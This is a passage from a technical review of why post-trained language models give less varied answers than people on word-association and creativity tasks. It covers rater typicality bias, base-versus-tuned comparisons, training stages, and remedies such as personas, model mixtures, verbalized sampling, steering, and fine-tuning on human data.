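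*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully.

### Raters who favour familiar text

The formula doesn't tell us which answer will win. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it will usually be the most familiar one, because of what they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters do the same, familiar answers earn extra reward:

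$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, the base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best distribution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers the last factor is the same, so training raises each reference probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescales. Suppose $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, which makes the power 3, and a model has three equally good associations with "beach":

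| Answer | Before training | Cubed | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| sand | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| sea | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| sun | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

The effective number of responses falls from 2.8 to 1.9, even though raters gained nothing in usefulness.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, each with a margin of 0.07.

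This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they do so because it is familiar. Of two equally correct answers, one may be clearer or better organised, which could make it both more probable and more helpful. The estimate also doesn't determine the size of the sharpening, which depends on $\beta$ and on the scale of the reward. The answers in HelpSteer are replies to ordinary requests, so the result doesn't establish that raters would prefer "sand" to "sea".

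Models now supply some preference judgements too, and they could have the same bias towards predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether post-training increases this bias in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They asked each version of a model which of two stories was better and checked whether its choices shifted towards the more predictable story as training went on. They found no clear shift, and the data are consistent with one of at most 2.7 percentage points on an average pair. The test covers only small models and no human raters, but it does not support the idea that models' judgements become steadily more biased towards predictable text.

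### Why a higher temperature doesn't simply undo it

Cubing the probabilities has the same effect as sampling the reference model at temperature 1/3. In the example, sampling the trained model at temperature 3 would therefore reverse the training exactly, because the cube roots of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Nonsense words would also return only to their original probabilities.

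Real models don't follow this formula exactly. If raters find some answers slightly better than others, raising the temperature to $1+\alpha/\beta$ shrinks the effect of those differences but doesn't remove it. The formula also applies the temperature to whole answers, while software applies it to one token at a time. Training stops before it reaches the theoretical optimum, and post-training includes other stages that the formula doesn't describe.

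At temperature 2, many of Mistral's answers were words that people didn't give. If post-training had only cubed the base model's probabilities, the answers at temperature 2 would still be more concentrated than the base model's own, so they should have stayed fairly sensible. Cubing is therefore a poor description of what happened to Mistral, unless the base model also gives many odd associations.

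In other models, the answers are far too concentrated for any temperature that users can set to spread them out. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to draw answers from a stated distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. On some of these tasks, the top token's logit was more than 14 above the runner-up's. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

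### Base models and their post-trained versions

Comparing a model before and after post-training is a more direct test than the mathematics. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1's base version, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four post-trained versions for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform, while the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. By the chi-squared statistic, most of the post-trained models were at least ten times as far from uniform as the base models.

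The number 7 was already the base models' most common answer, as the sharpening account predicts. But the bias persisted after West and Potts used temperature to adjust for differences in entropy, so post-training probably did more than sharpen the original distribution.

The same models played rock paper scissors against a program that could read their next-move probabilities. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost by a net 15 points per 100 rounds, and Meta's post-trained version lost by 50. In a small poetry contest, human judges rated the base models' poems the most original but found the post-trained models' poems more pleasant.

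Some of the difference in this comparison could come from the prompt format. West and Potts gave each model its usual format, which for post-trained models includes a chat template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the model's weights. They took the difference between a base model's weights and its tuned version's, then added a quarter of it to the base weights, then half, and so on. Adding more of this weight difference moved the answers further from the requested distribution in both Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2.

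They also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five stated distributions, such as a fair coin. They measured the total variation distance from the target, on which 0 is a perfect match:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B (version 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A base model can score well on an even target by ignoring the instructions and answering haphazardly. That doesn't fully explain the base models' good scores, because Mistral's and Qwen's base versions also came within 0.08 of a 70/30 split. But all three base models missed both uneven five-way targets by about 0.3 or more.

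More training alone doesn't seem to cause the narrowing. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained further from the same base model, on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code, and scored 0.17. Mistral's result shows that the narrowing doesn't require RLHF, since the model's developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

An earlier version of Mistral 7B gave the most varied word associations of the three models Rodriguez and colleagues tested, but skipping RLHF may not fully explain its variety. In Jang and colleagues' test, Mistral's tuned version did worse than Llama's, so the ranking of models depends on the task as well as the training method.

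### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, then apply preference training and sometimes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For preference training, they now often use direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims for the same optimal distribution as RLHF without fitting a separate reward function.

Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poem continuations after successive training stages of Tulu 3 70B, which builds on Llama 3.1. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories. Both teams used embeddings to measure how much the outputs differed in meaning.

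Olmo 3's developers trained several lines of models from one base model. They trained the Think line on long reasoning examples written by only two other models, and the Instruct line on a wider mix. For the RL-Zero models, they skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage. A dash marks a skipped stage or a value shown only in a chart.

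| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% | – |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

In Tulu and in both full Olmo lines, more than half of the total loss of diversity came before any preference training. Typicality bias in the preference data can't directly explain that part. It could still contribute indirectly, because many of the example answers come from models that had already gone through preference training.

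The choice of training examples affects diversity as much as the training method does. Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model that had lost 62% of its diversity, and training on a wider mix of examples recovered a median of 40% of that loss. Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that most of the change happened at the supervised stage. Zephyr's stories became 25% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning, as measured by a base model from another family, and DPO did not lower the figure further.

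Preference training accounted for a larger share of the change in Jang and colleagues' test of OLMo-2. The distance from the target rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, then by nearly the same amount, to 0.41, after DPO. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) tested Olmo 3 Think on logic puzzles with several correct solutions. The model already favoured one solution after supervised fine-tuning and favoured it more after DPO. However, the recommended system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) had also changed, and when they held the prompt fixed, they could no longer detect a clear effect of DPO.

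The RL-Zero models kept almost all of their variety, which counts against the theory that maximising reward is enough to cause collapse. But maximising reward may reduce variety only in the kinds of answer that training rewards. RL-Zero's training did not reward creative writing, so its stories should stay varied. On grade-school mathematics, which does have right answers, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

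Some of the lost diversity was also worth losing, because base models make more mistakes and those mistakes vary. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers only, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. A base model's word associations would probably include some nonsense too, and losing it would reduce variety without making the model less like people.

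These findings revise the early accounts, which mostly blamed RLHF. In the 2022 post "Mysteries of mode collapse", the pseudonymous researcher janus described an OpenAI model whose answers were oddly fixed and attributed this to RLHF. Janus later added a correction saying that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced diversity in summaries, and O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) traced the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward stage. Later work confirms that preference training can narrow a model's answers, but shows that supervised fine-tuning can narrow them as much or more.

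### Are the other answers gone?

Post-training seems to make many answers rare without eliminating them. In Hou and Tang's hardest puzzles, which had six solutions, models gave the least common one only 4% to 10% of the time. When an added clue ruled out every other solution, they gave that one at least 95% of the time. The clue also makes the puzzle easier, so this result shows that the models can reach the solution, but not that they had evaluated it when they gave other answers.

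Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to name a US state. The models kept giving the same few answers when asked directly, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to list many states and give each a probability, the probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. The model had evidently retained a much wider distribution than its direct answers showed.

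In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) reduced repetition in six post-trained models by scaling up a small share of their weights, without new training data. This suggests that the models still had other answers available.

### Prompts that ask for one short answer

The prompts in word-association studies may also narrow models' answers. Abramski and colleagues asked for answers "as short as possible", which discourages phrases such as "the winner takes it all", one Slovene speaker's response to "winner". Schiekiera and colleagues told models to put their strongest association first. A model trained to give the best answer may treat this as a request for the most common association, while a person can still draw only on their own.

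Nobody has measured this effect on word associations, although it would be easy to do by running the same model with and without each instruction. The effect could be large, because in Garcia-Lorite and Merino's test, asking for a single album instead of a ranked list changed the favourite.

Details that shouldn't matter can determine which answer a model favours. When Hou and Tang reversed the order in which their puzzles listed the possible values, the solution they expected to benefit gained 42 to 49 percentage points in their three main models. Similar details in a word-association prompt could push a model towards the same answer in every run.

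### Filters on offensive words

Xiao and colleagues suggest that safety controls suppress words such as "sex", but they didn't test this, for example by comparing models with and without such controls.

A rough calculation supports their view that such filters explain little of the gap. Suppose a filter blocked one in every twenty human answers, and the blocked answers were no more varied than the rest. Removing them would lower the entropy by at most

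$$0.05 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.05} + 0.95 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

The gap between people and GPT-4o was 2.86 bits, ten times as much. One answer in twenty is also probably too high an estimate for cues such as "although". Filtering could explain why particular words are missing, but not why models give so few of the harmless ones.

### Written text and lived experience

People write for readers and choose words that fit a sentence, so text is an imperfect record of what a word brings to mind. Vintar and Javoršek cite earlier research in which models trained directly on people's associations generally predicted human judgements better than models trained on text. In their own data, models responded to the Slovene word for "dangerous" with near-synonyms such as "risky" and "hazardous", while people answered with words such as "man" and "dog".

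This may explain why models give different words from people, but it doesn't explain why they give fewer. Text contains many different words near "beach", and a base model has to give all of them some probability. The US states example also suggests that a model can learn a broad distribution from text and still give narrow answers. The explanation would be much stronger if base models gave far fewer associations than people on SWOW cues.

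Xiao and colleagues propose that models give a narrow range of answers because they have no bodily experience of the world. Rodriguez and colleagues draw a similar contrast between people, who learn language in real situations, and models, which learn it from text. Neither team tested the idea. Personal experience does affect human answers. One Slovene speaker answered "mom" with "granny baking strudel", and another answered "shot" with "Sarajevo", probably because of the siege.

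Lack of a body can't explain the differences between models, however. Neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Claude 3.5 Haiku has one, yet Llama's associations were far more varied. Models' associations also aren't noticeably more abstract than people's. Rodriguez and colleagues divided each response's concreteness rating by its cue's and found an average of 1.14 for people and between 1.05 and 1.18 for the three models. On abstract cues, people moved further towards concrete words than the models did, but the overall effect was tiny.

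Training on images gives a model some information about the world beyond text. The two models in Zhao and colleagues' picture test could process images, and their answers were still less varied than people's. But both had gone through post-training, so the test results can't be used to separate the effects of missing experience from those of post-training.

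## Can personas, mixed models or further training restore human variety?

If post-training makes other answers rare without removing them, some should be recoverable. Researchers have tried giving models personas, pooling the answers of several models, asking for lists of answers with probabilities, and changing the models themselves. Several of these methods add variety, but most leave a large gap between models and people. The most promising is training a model on individual people's word associations, though the evidence so far is a conference abstract.

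A remedy also has to add answers that people would give, which raising the temperature often fails to do.

### Personas taken from real participants

Researchers use persona prompts to make repeated runs differ from one another as people do.

Abramski and colleagues tested personas in 2024 on all 12,282 SWOW cues. They ran Mistral 7B once with the cues alone and once with profiles added. In the second run, they told the model to answer as the SWOW participant whose trial it was replacing, so the simulated participants had the same mix of ages and genders as the real ones.

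| | People | Mistral without profiles | Mistral with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different responses, all cues together | 134,217 | 43,993 | 32,792 |
| Different first responses | 64,824 | 23,438 | 20,482 |
| Different third responses | 76,817 | 31,733 | 19,880 |
| Different responses per cue (filtered network) | 87.3 | 32.0 | 27.1 |
| Missing responses | 7.6% | 4.5% | 13.2% |
| Responses removed as nonsense | – | 0.75% | 4.32% |

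The profiles made Mistral's answers less varied. The total number of different responses fell by a quarter, and the number per cue fell by 15%. Mistral also gave 9% fewer usable answers with profiles, but that explains only part of the drop. Losing 9% of a sample removes less than 9% of its different words, because most of the lost answers are repeats.

Most of the loss of variety was in the later answers. With profiles, the number of different first responses fell by 13% and third responses by 37%. Without profiles, Mistral used more different words for its third response than for its first, as people do, but with them it used slightly fewer.

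With profiles, the answers also became noisier and slightly less human. Mistral produced nearly six times as much nonsense, and the share of its associations that people also gave fell from 46% to 43%. Without profiles, three of its ten most common responses to "man" ("human", "male" and "person") were also in the human top ten. With profiles, none were, and its most common responses were "car", "work" and "job".

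The rise in nonsense suggests that Mistral handled the longer prompt poorly, and a more capable model might do better with a profile. Xiao and colleagues tested two such models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, but used a persona on every trial, so their data can't show whether the personas added any variety. Even with personas, GPT-4o's entropy was 2.86 bits below people's.

In the same study, the models responded only weakly to the education level in the persona. People with a bachelor's degree gave the most varied associations. Their entropy was 0.31 bits higher than that of people who had finished only high school and 0.14 bits higher than that of people with a master's degree. Llama showed no significant difference between any of these groups. GPT-4o showed a difference of 0.05 bits between high school and bachelor's degree, and none between bachelor's and master's. GPT-4o's effect is about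 a seventh of the human one, though Xiao and colleagues describe it as slightly smaller. The effective number of responses was 24% higher with a bachelor's degree than with only high school among people, and 3% higher in GPT-4o.

Small samples understate entropy more for people than for a repetitive model, so sample size could explain some of this contrast if one education group gave more responses per cue than the others. The models did better on age and gender, where their broad trends looked similar to the human ones.

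### Why demographic details can't add much

The entropy of a whole set of answers splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{response} \mid \text{persona}) + I(\text{response};\, \text{persona})$$

The first part is the entropy of the answers given under each persona, averaged across personas. The second is the mutual information between persona and answer, which measures how much knowing the persona helps predict the answer. Mutual information is zero if every persona gives the same mix of answers.

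A persona prompt mainly affects the second part. To close a gap of 2.86 bits that way, the persona would have to provide 2.86 more bits of information about the answer than it does now. Dividing the simulated participants into seven equal groups with no answers in common would provide slightly less than that.

Human groups don't differ nearly that much. Xiao and colleagues cite Hu and Collier (2024) as finding that demographic prompting typically explains less than 10% of the variation in people's responses to subjective language tasks. Most human variety is therefore among people of the same age, gender and education. To close the whole gap with demographic personas, a model would have to exaggerate group differences until young women and old men, for example, gave entirely different answers to "beach".

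Richer personal information might do better because it can distinguish people within a demographic group. In Zhao and colleagues' picture test, prompts with participants' own answers raised entropy more than simple personas did. But in Murthy and colleagues' colour task, random sentences also added more diversity than personas, so some of the gain from any long prompt may be noise.

### Pooling answers from several models

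If one model behaves somewhat like one person, a group of different models might behave like a group of people. The formula for personas also applies here, with the choice of model in place of the persona. Mixing seven models in equal parts can multiply the typical effective number of responses by at most seven, and it reaches that limit only if no two models ever give the same answer.

Mixing models often fails to restore human variety. For the cue "beach", an equal mixture of the three models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested would answer "sand" 60% of the time, more often than people do. The models' 300 runs contain at most 20 different answers, while a hundred people gave 30.

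In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) tested whether models' answers to three creativity tasks resemble one another more than people's do. Their 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, gives the detailed results. They collected answers from 22 models and 102 people recruited online. For the statistical tests, they kept seven models from seven developers, all released in 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B.

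One of the tasks, Forward Flow, is close to free association. A participant starts from a word such as "candle" and keeps writing the next word that comes to mind, for up to 20 words. The other tasks were to list ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible (the Divergent Association Task) and to think of creative uses for a common object such as a fork (the Alternative Uses Test).

Wenger and Kenett joined each respondent's answers to a prompt into one string, converted it to an embedding, and measured the distance between every pair of respondents. A distance of 0 means the answers have the same meaning, and larger distances mean they differ more. The effect size is the difference between the human and model average distances divided by the pooled standard deviation, and by convention 0.8 or more is large.

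| Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 1.1 |

The models' answers were much more alike than people's on every task, although models and people had similar average scores for originality. A single answer from a model can therefore look original even when other models gave nearly the same one.

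The last row of the table is a control for format. Models tended to phrase their uses similarly, which could make their answers look alike even if the ideas differed. Changing the prompt so that the models' answers were about as long as people's made little difference. But when Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, the gap between models and people shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. They conclude that the similarity lies in the substance of the answers. The remaining gap supports this, but format could account for as much as half of the original gap on this task.

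They also checked whether online participants had secretly used chatbots, which would make people look less varied than they are. Answers that other researchers had collected in person around 2022, before chatbots were common, had roughly the same variety as the online answers.

The reported p-values are less convincing than the effect sizes because the tests treat pairs of models as independent. Seven models make only 21 pairs for each prompt, and each model is in six of them, so the tests overstate how certain the result is.

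Choosing models from different companies didn't seem to help. Five versions of Llama had an average distance of 0.441 on the Alternative Uses Test, compared with 0.445 for the models from different developers. The comparison had very little statistical power, so a small benefit is still possible. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger suggests that commercial models are similar because they have all learned from the same data, essentially the whole internet.

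Other evidence shows models converging on particular answers. When Schapiro and colleagues gave the Divergent Association Task to six models, "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families. Hou and Tang found that two models favoured the same solution on 63% to 91% of their symbolic puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

### Does a mixture beat its best member?

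Wenger and Kenett didn't measure how much variety a mixture gains over repeated runs of one model. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, come closer. They used data from 106 people who had one minute to say as many words beginning with F as they could, and gave the task to 34 models in 45 configurations, some with reasoning switched on. Each configuration answered once for each participant, with a prompt that stated that person's age, education and number of correct words. They had to include the word count because models given only age and education produced far too many words.

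People gave 476 different words in 1,790 answers. Of the 21 configurations that reliably gave about the requested number of words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most varied, with 226 different words, followed by o3-mini with 193. Grok 4.1 Fast was the least varied, with 62. These counts can be compared with the count for a single SWOW cue, because all the answers were to the same letter.

To test mixtures, Qiu and colleagues picked a random configuration for each of the 106 participants and pooled the answers. They did this 1,000 times. The mixtures had 179 different words on average and never more than 214, so none was as varied as Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

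The researchers conclude that mixing models failed, but that depends on what the mixture is compared with. The 21 configurations averaged 117 different words, so a typical mixture had about 50% more variety than a typical member. Only two configurations were more varied than the average mixture. Mixing is therefore sensible for someone who doesn't know which model is the most varied, though it closed only about a sixth of the gap between the average configuration and people.

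Shared vocabulary limits how much variety a mixture of models can add. For each pair of configurations, Qiu and colleagues divided the number of words they had in common by the size of the smaller vocabulary. The average was 0.74, and 0.90 for pairs of Anthropic models. Because the measure uses the smaller vocabulary, it can be high even when one model gives many words that the other never does. But a mixture can only gain from words its members don't share, and there were few of these.

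Newer models were not more varied. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 110 different words and Claude 4 Sonnet 74, both far fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 226. Reasoning had no consistent effect: it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count to 137, while GPT-5.2's count rose from 139 at low reasoning effort to 158 at high effort.

### Telling the model to be creative

The simplest remedy is to ask for more unusual answers. Wenger and Kenett tried several system prompts on the Alternative Uses Test. With the standard prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", the average distance between models was 0.459. A prompt that asked for imaginative answers raised it to 0.503. A longer version, which also told the models they were taking a creativity test and would receive $200 for the highest score, raised it to 0.576.

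The longer prompt closed about 40% of the gap between models and people, though Wenger and Kenett describe the gains as slight. It also slightly raised the originality of individual answers. A prompt that told the models to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from giving any unusual instruction.

Asking a model to be creative also changes the free-association task, since most people aren't trying to be original when they do it. The model might match the entropy of people's answers by avoiding "sand", their most common answer to "beach".

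### Asking for a distribution instead of an answer

In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the researcher asks the model for several candidate answers, each with a probability, instead of asking for one answer many times. Software then picks one of the candidates at random according to those probabilities. For "beach", a model might write "sand 0.45, sea 0.25, sun 0.15, waves 0.10, towel 0.05", and the software would choose "sand" 45% of the time.

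A model's stated distribution can be quite different from its sampled one, which is found by counting its direct answers over many runs. The stated distribution is text, so a model can write that "sand" has a probability of 0.45 even if it would answer "sand" every time. Zhang and colleagues' test with US states showed this kind of mismatch.

The software has to make the draw because models sample poorly even when the prompt states the probabilities, as Jang and colleagues found.

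The length of the list limits the variety of responses. If a model writes the same five words in every run, a hundred draws can produce at most five different responses and 2.3 bits of entropy, well below the variety in people's answers to "beach". To get closer, the model would need to write a much longer list or vary its list from run to run. With a long list, it would also have to assign sensible probabilities to rare answers.

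The stated probabilities can also be ambiguous, because they might estimate how often the model would give each answer, how common each answer is in text, or how often people would give it. A researcher who wants to simulate a population should explicitly ask how often people would give each answer. The numbers are then a prediction about people and only weak evidence of which word the model itself would give.

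### Shuffling the question

Hou and Tang compared verbalized sampling with randomised presentation on logic puzzles with two to six correct solutions. Some puzzles used abstract symbols, and others used ordinary sentences about people and houses. For each request, they shuffled the order of the facts and the possible values. On the symbolic puzzles, they also swapped the values' labels, then translated the answers back before counting them.

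They measured breadth as the effective number of solutions divided by the number of correct ones:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{B \sum_w q(w)^2}$$

Here $B$ is the number of correct solutions and $q(w)$ is the share of the model's valid answers that were $w$. If a puzzle has four solutions and the model gives only two of them, equally often, the breadth is 50%.

| Change | Effect on breadth, symbolic puzzles |
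|---|---|
| Shuffled presentation | +28 to +43 points |
| Random search order written into the prompt | +26 to +49 points |
| Temperature raised by 0.25 | +2 to +7 points |
| Instruction to choose a solution at random | −3 to +2 points |

Asking the models to choose at random did almost nothing, but adding randomness to the prompt by shuffling worked well. This is apparently because models tend to give the first solution they find, and shuffling changes the order in which they search, while an instruction to be random doesn't. Shuffling also reduced accuracy only slightly.

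Verbalized sampling broadened the answers by 23 to 24 points less than shuffling did in the three models that Hou and Tang compared directly. It still broadened them by at least a few points, more than the instruction to choose at random did. On the puzzles in ordinary language, shuffling clearly beat verbalized sampling in two of the four models.

Puzzles may be an unfair test of verbalized sampling, because the model has to solve the puzzle five times to write five candidates. Listing five words that go with "beach" is much easier.

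Shuffling looks less promising for word association, because a single cue has no list of facts or options to reorder. The puzzles also show that shuffling fails when the model's preference doesn't come from the order of the text. When Hou and Tang asked for a meeting time, most models favoured the earliest possible one, and shuffling the participants and their appointments did not broaden the answers. A preference for "sand" after "beach" probably doesn't depend on order either, since it comes from what the model has learned about beaches.

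A researcher could still randomise the rest of the prompt by changing the worked example from run to run, or by starting each run with a few other cues, as a SWOW session does. This would remove one artificial source of agreement between runs, but Murthy and colleagues found only small gains from adding random sentences, so it probably wouldn't do much more.

### Steering a model towards unusual answers

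Researchers can also intervene inside an open-weight model. Schapiro and colleagues developed a three-step method called CreativityNeuro, which strengthens the weights that seem to matter most for creative answers.

First, the researchers run the model on creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and on matching uncreative ones, such as "Be precise". For each weight $W_{ij}$ they calculate an importance score

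$$S_{ij} = \sum |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert x_j \rVert$$

where $x_j$ is the input that the weight acts on, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the prompts. A weight scores highly if it is large and often receives strong input.

Next, they select the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the uncreative ones, and multiply them by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The method does not require examples of creative answers.

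They compared it with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations as it writes, without changing its weights. These numbers were the average difference between the activations for high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the Divergent Association Task.

Both methods reduced repetition on that task. In six unmodified models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, their ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of their output. CreativityNeuro lowered this to about 15%, and activation steering to 19%. Schapiro and colleagues report that CreativityNeuro raised the entropy of the models' vocabulary by 10%, an increase of 0.59 nats (entropy with natural logarithms). Since $e^{0.59}$ is about 1.8, the effective number of words rose by about 80%. For activation steering it rose by about 50%.

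The gains were much smaller on other tasks. When the models suggested uses for objects, CreativityNeuro lowered the average similarity between answers from the same model by 2.4%, and activation steering lowered it by 6.6%. When they invented game-show challenges, CreativityNeuro lowered it by 5.5% and activation steering by 3.0%. The researchers had chosen the settings for each model by its score on the Divergent Association Task, so both methods probably perform best on that task.

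CreativityNeuro also lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, by 3 percentage points on average. The researchers tried to prevent this by leaving out weights that mattered for MMLU questions, but accuracy fell slightly further. In a study with 720 human raters, the steered models' ideas for using objects were rated more original and surprising but less useful.

These results don't show that steering makes a model's variety more human. Schapiro and colleagues compared repetition in the steered models with repetition in the unmodified models, not with people. They also tuned the method on a task that rewards unrelated words, which is nearly the opposite of free association. A model steered this way might give more distinct responses to "beach", but some would probably have nothing to do with beaches.

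### Training on people's own associations

The most direct remedy is to train a model on people's responses. De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the responses of individual SWOW participants, using the original task instructions. They presented the work as a conference poster in September 2026, and the abstract gives only a few numerical results.

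It matters that they used individual responses. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model receives a penalty of $-\log q(r)$ for each example, where $q(r)$ is the probability it gave to the response $r$. If people give that response with probability $p(r)$, the average penalty is

$$-\sum_r p(r) \log q(r) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The human entropy $H(p)$ is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence between the human probabilities and the model's. If 47 of 100 people answer "beach" with "sand", the loss is lowest when the model gives "sand" a probability of 0.47. Training only on the most common response to each cue would instead push the probability of "sand" towards 1. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore reduce or restore variety, depending on how varied the examples are.

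De Deyne and colleagues tested the model on SWOW cues left out of its fine-tuning and on newly collected, unpublished data, which could not have been in Llama's original training text. The strongest human association had a median rank of 1 among the fine-tuned model's responses, compared with 3 among the untuned model's.

A change in temperature could not have produced this improvement, at least for one-token words, because it doesn't alter their ranking.

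The researchers produced the match in diversity themselves, by adjusting the temperature until the model's responses were as diverse as people's. It matters more whether the answers still resemble people's at that temperature. In Rodriguez and colleagues' test, the untuned Llama's answers became much less typical than people's before they became as varied.

The fine-tuned model seems to do much better. According to De Deyne and colleagues, its distribution of responses to a cue approached the reliability of independent human samples, meaning that it agreed with human data almost as well as a second group of people would. That is about the best any model could do, because two groups of people don't agree perfectly either. The model also acquired people's preference for short, common and concrete words. It is hard to judge how well it reproduces rare answers, because the median rank of 1 concerns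 only the most common answer, and the abstract does not give the chosen temperature, the entropy or the number of different responses per cue.

De Deyne and colleagues also used the fine-tuned model's associations to predict how quickly people recognise words and read them aloud. The predictions were nearly as good as those based on human norms, and much better than the untuned model's. Xiao and colleagues had found that associations from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B predicted such reaction times less well than human associations did. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved more than the model's ability to imitate SWOW answers.

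Fine-tuning needs human data to learn from. For the 12,000 English cues in SWOW, researchers can already use the human answers. A fine-tuned model would be more useful for cues that no norm covers, and results on new cues suggest it could work there.

Matching the population also doesn't make each run resemble a particular person, because runs with the same prompt still draw from the same distribution. Reproducing stable differences between people would require training that links each person's answers across many cues or to personal characteristics. De Deyne and colleagues are working on versions that take demographics into account.

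## How should a model's distribution be compared with a human one?

A model's answers can be as varied as people's but consist of different words. Measures of variety can also give different results for the same data. In France and Albinsson's word-association test, the students ranked second on normalised entropy but were about average on a measure of concentration. A fuller comparison takes how often people and the model gave each word and summarises the differences as a single distance.

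### Three distances and the problem of zeros

Let $P(i)$ be the share of people's answers that were word $i$, and $Q(i)$ the share of the model's. Common distances include the total variation distance (half the summed differences in share), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is built from KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log_2\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

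$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0, when the distributions match, to 1 bit, but KL divergence has no upper limit. KL is infinite if people gave even one word that the model never gave, because $Q(i)$ is then zero and the formula divides by it. A hundred runs of a model nearly always miss at least one human answer.

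To get a finite number, researchers replace the zeros with a small value, or floor. The result then depends heavily on the floor. Take the cue "beach", for which Qwen2.5-32B always answered "sand" while 53% of people gave one of 29 other words. If those words were equally common and the floor is $\varepsilon$, the divergence from people to Qwen is

$$0.47\log_2 0.47 + 0.53\log_2\frac{0.53/29}{\varepsilon}$$

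| Distance between people and Qwen for "beach" | Value |
|---|---|
| KL from people to Qwen, no floor | infinite |
| KL from people to Qwen, floor of $10^{-6}$ | 7.0 bits |
| KL from people to Qwen, floor of $10^{-10}$ | 14.0 bits |
| KL from Qwen to people | 1.1 bits |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.34 bits |
| Total variation | 0.53 |

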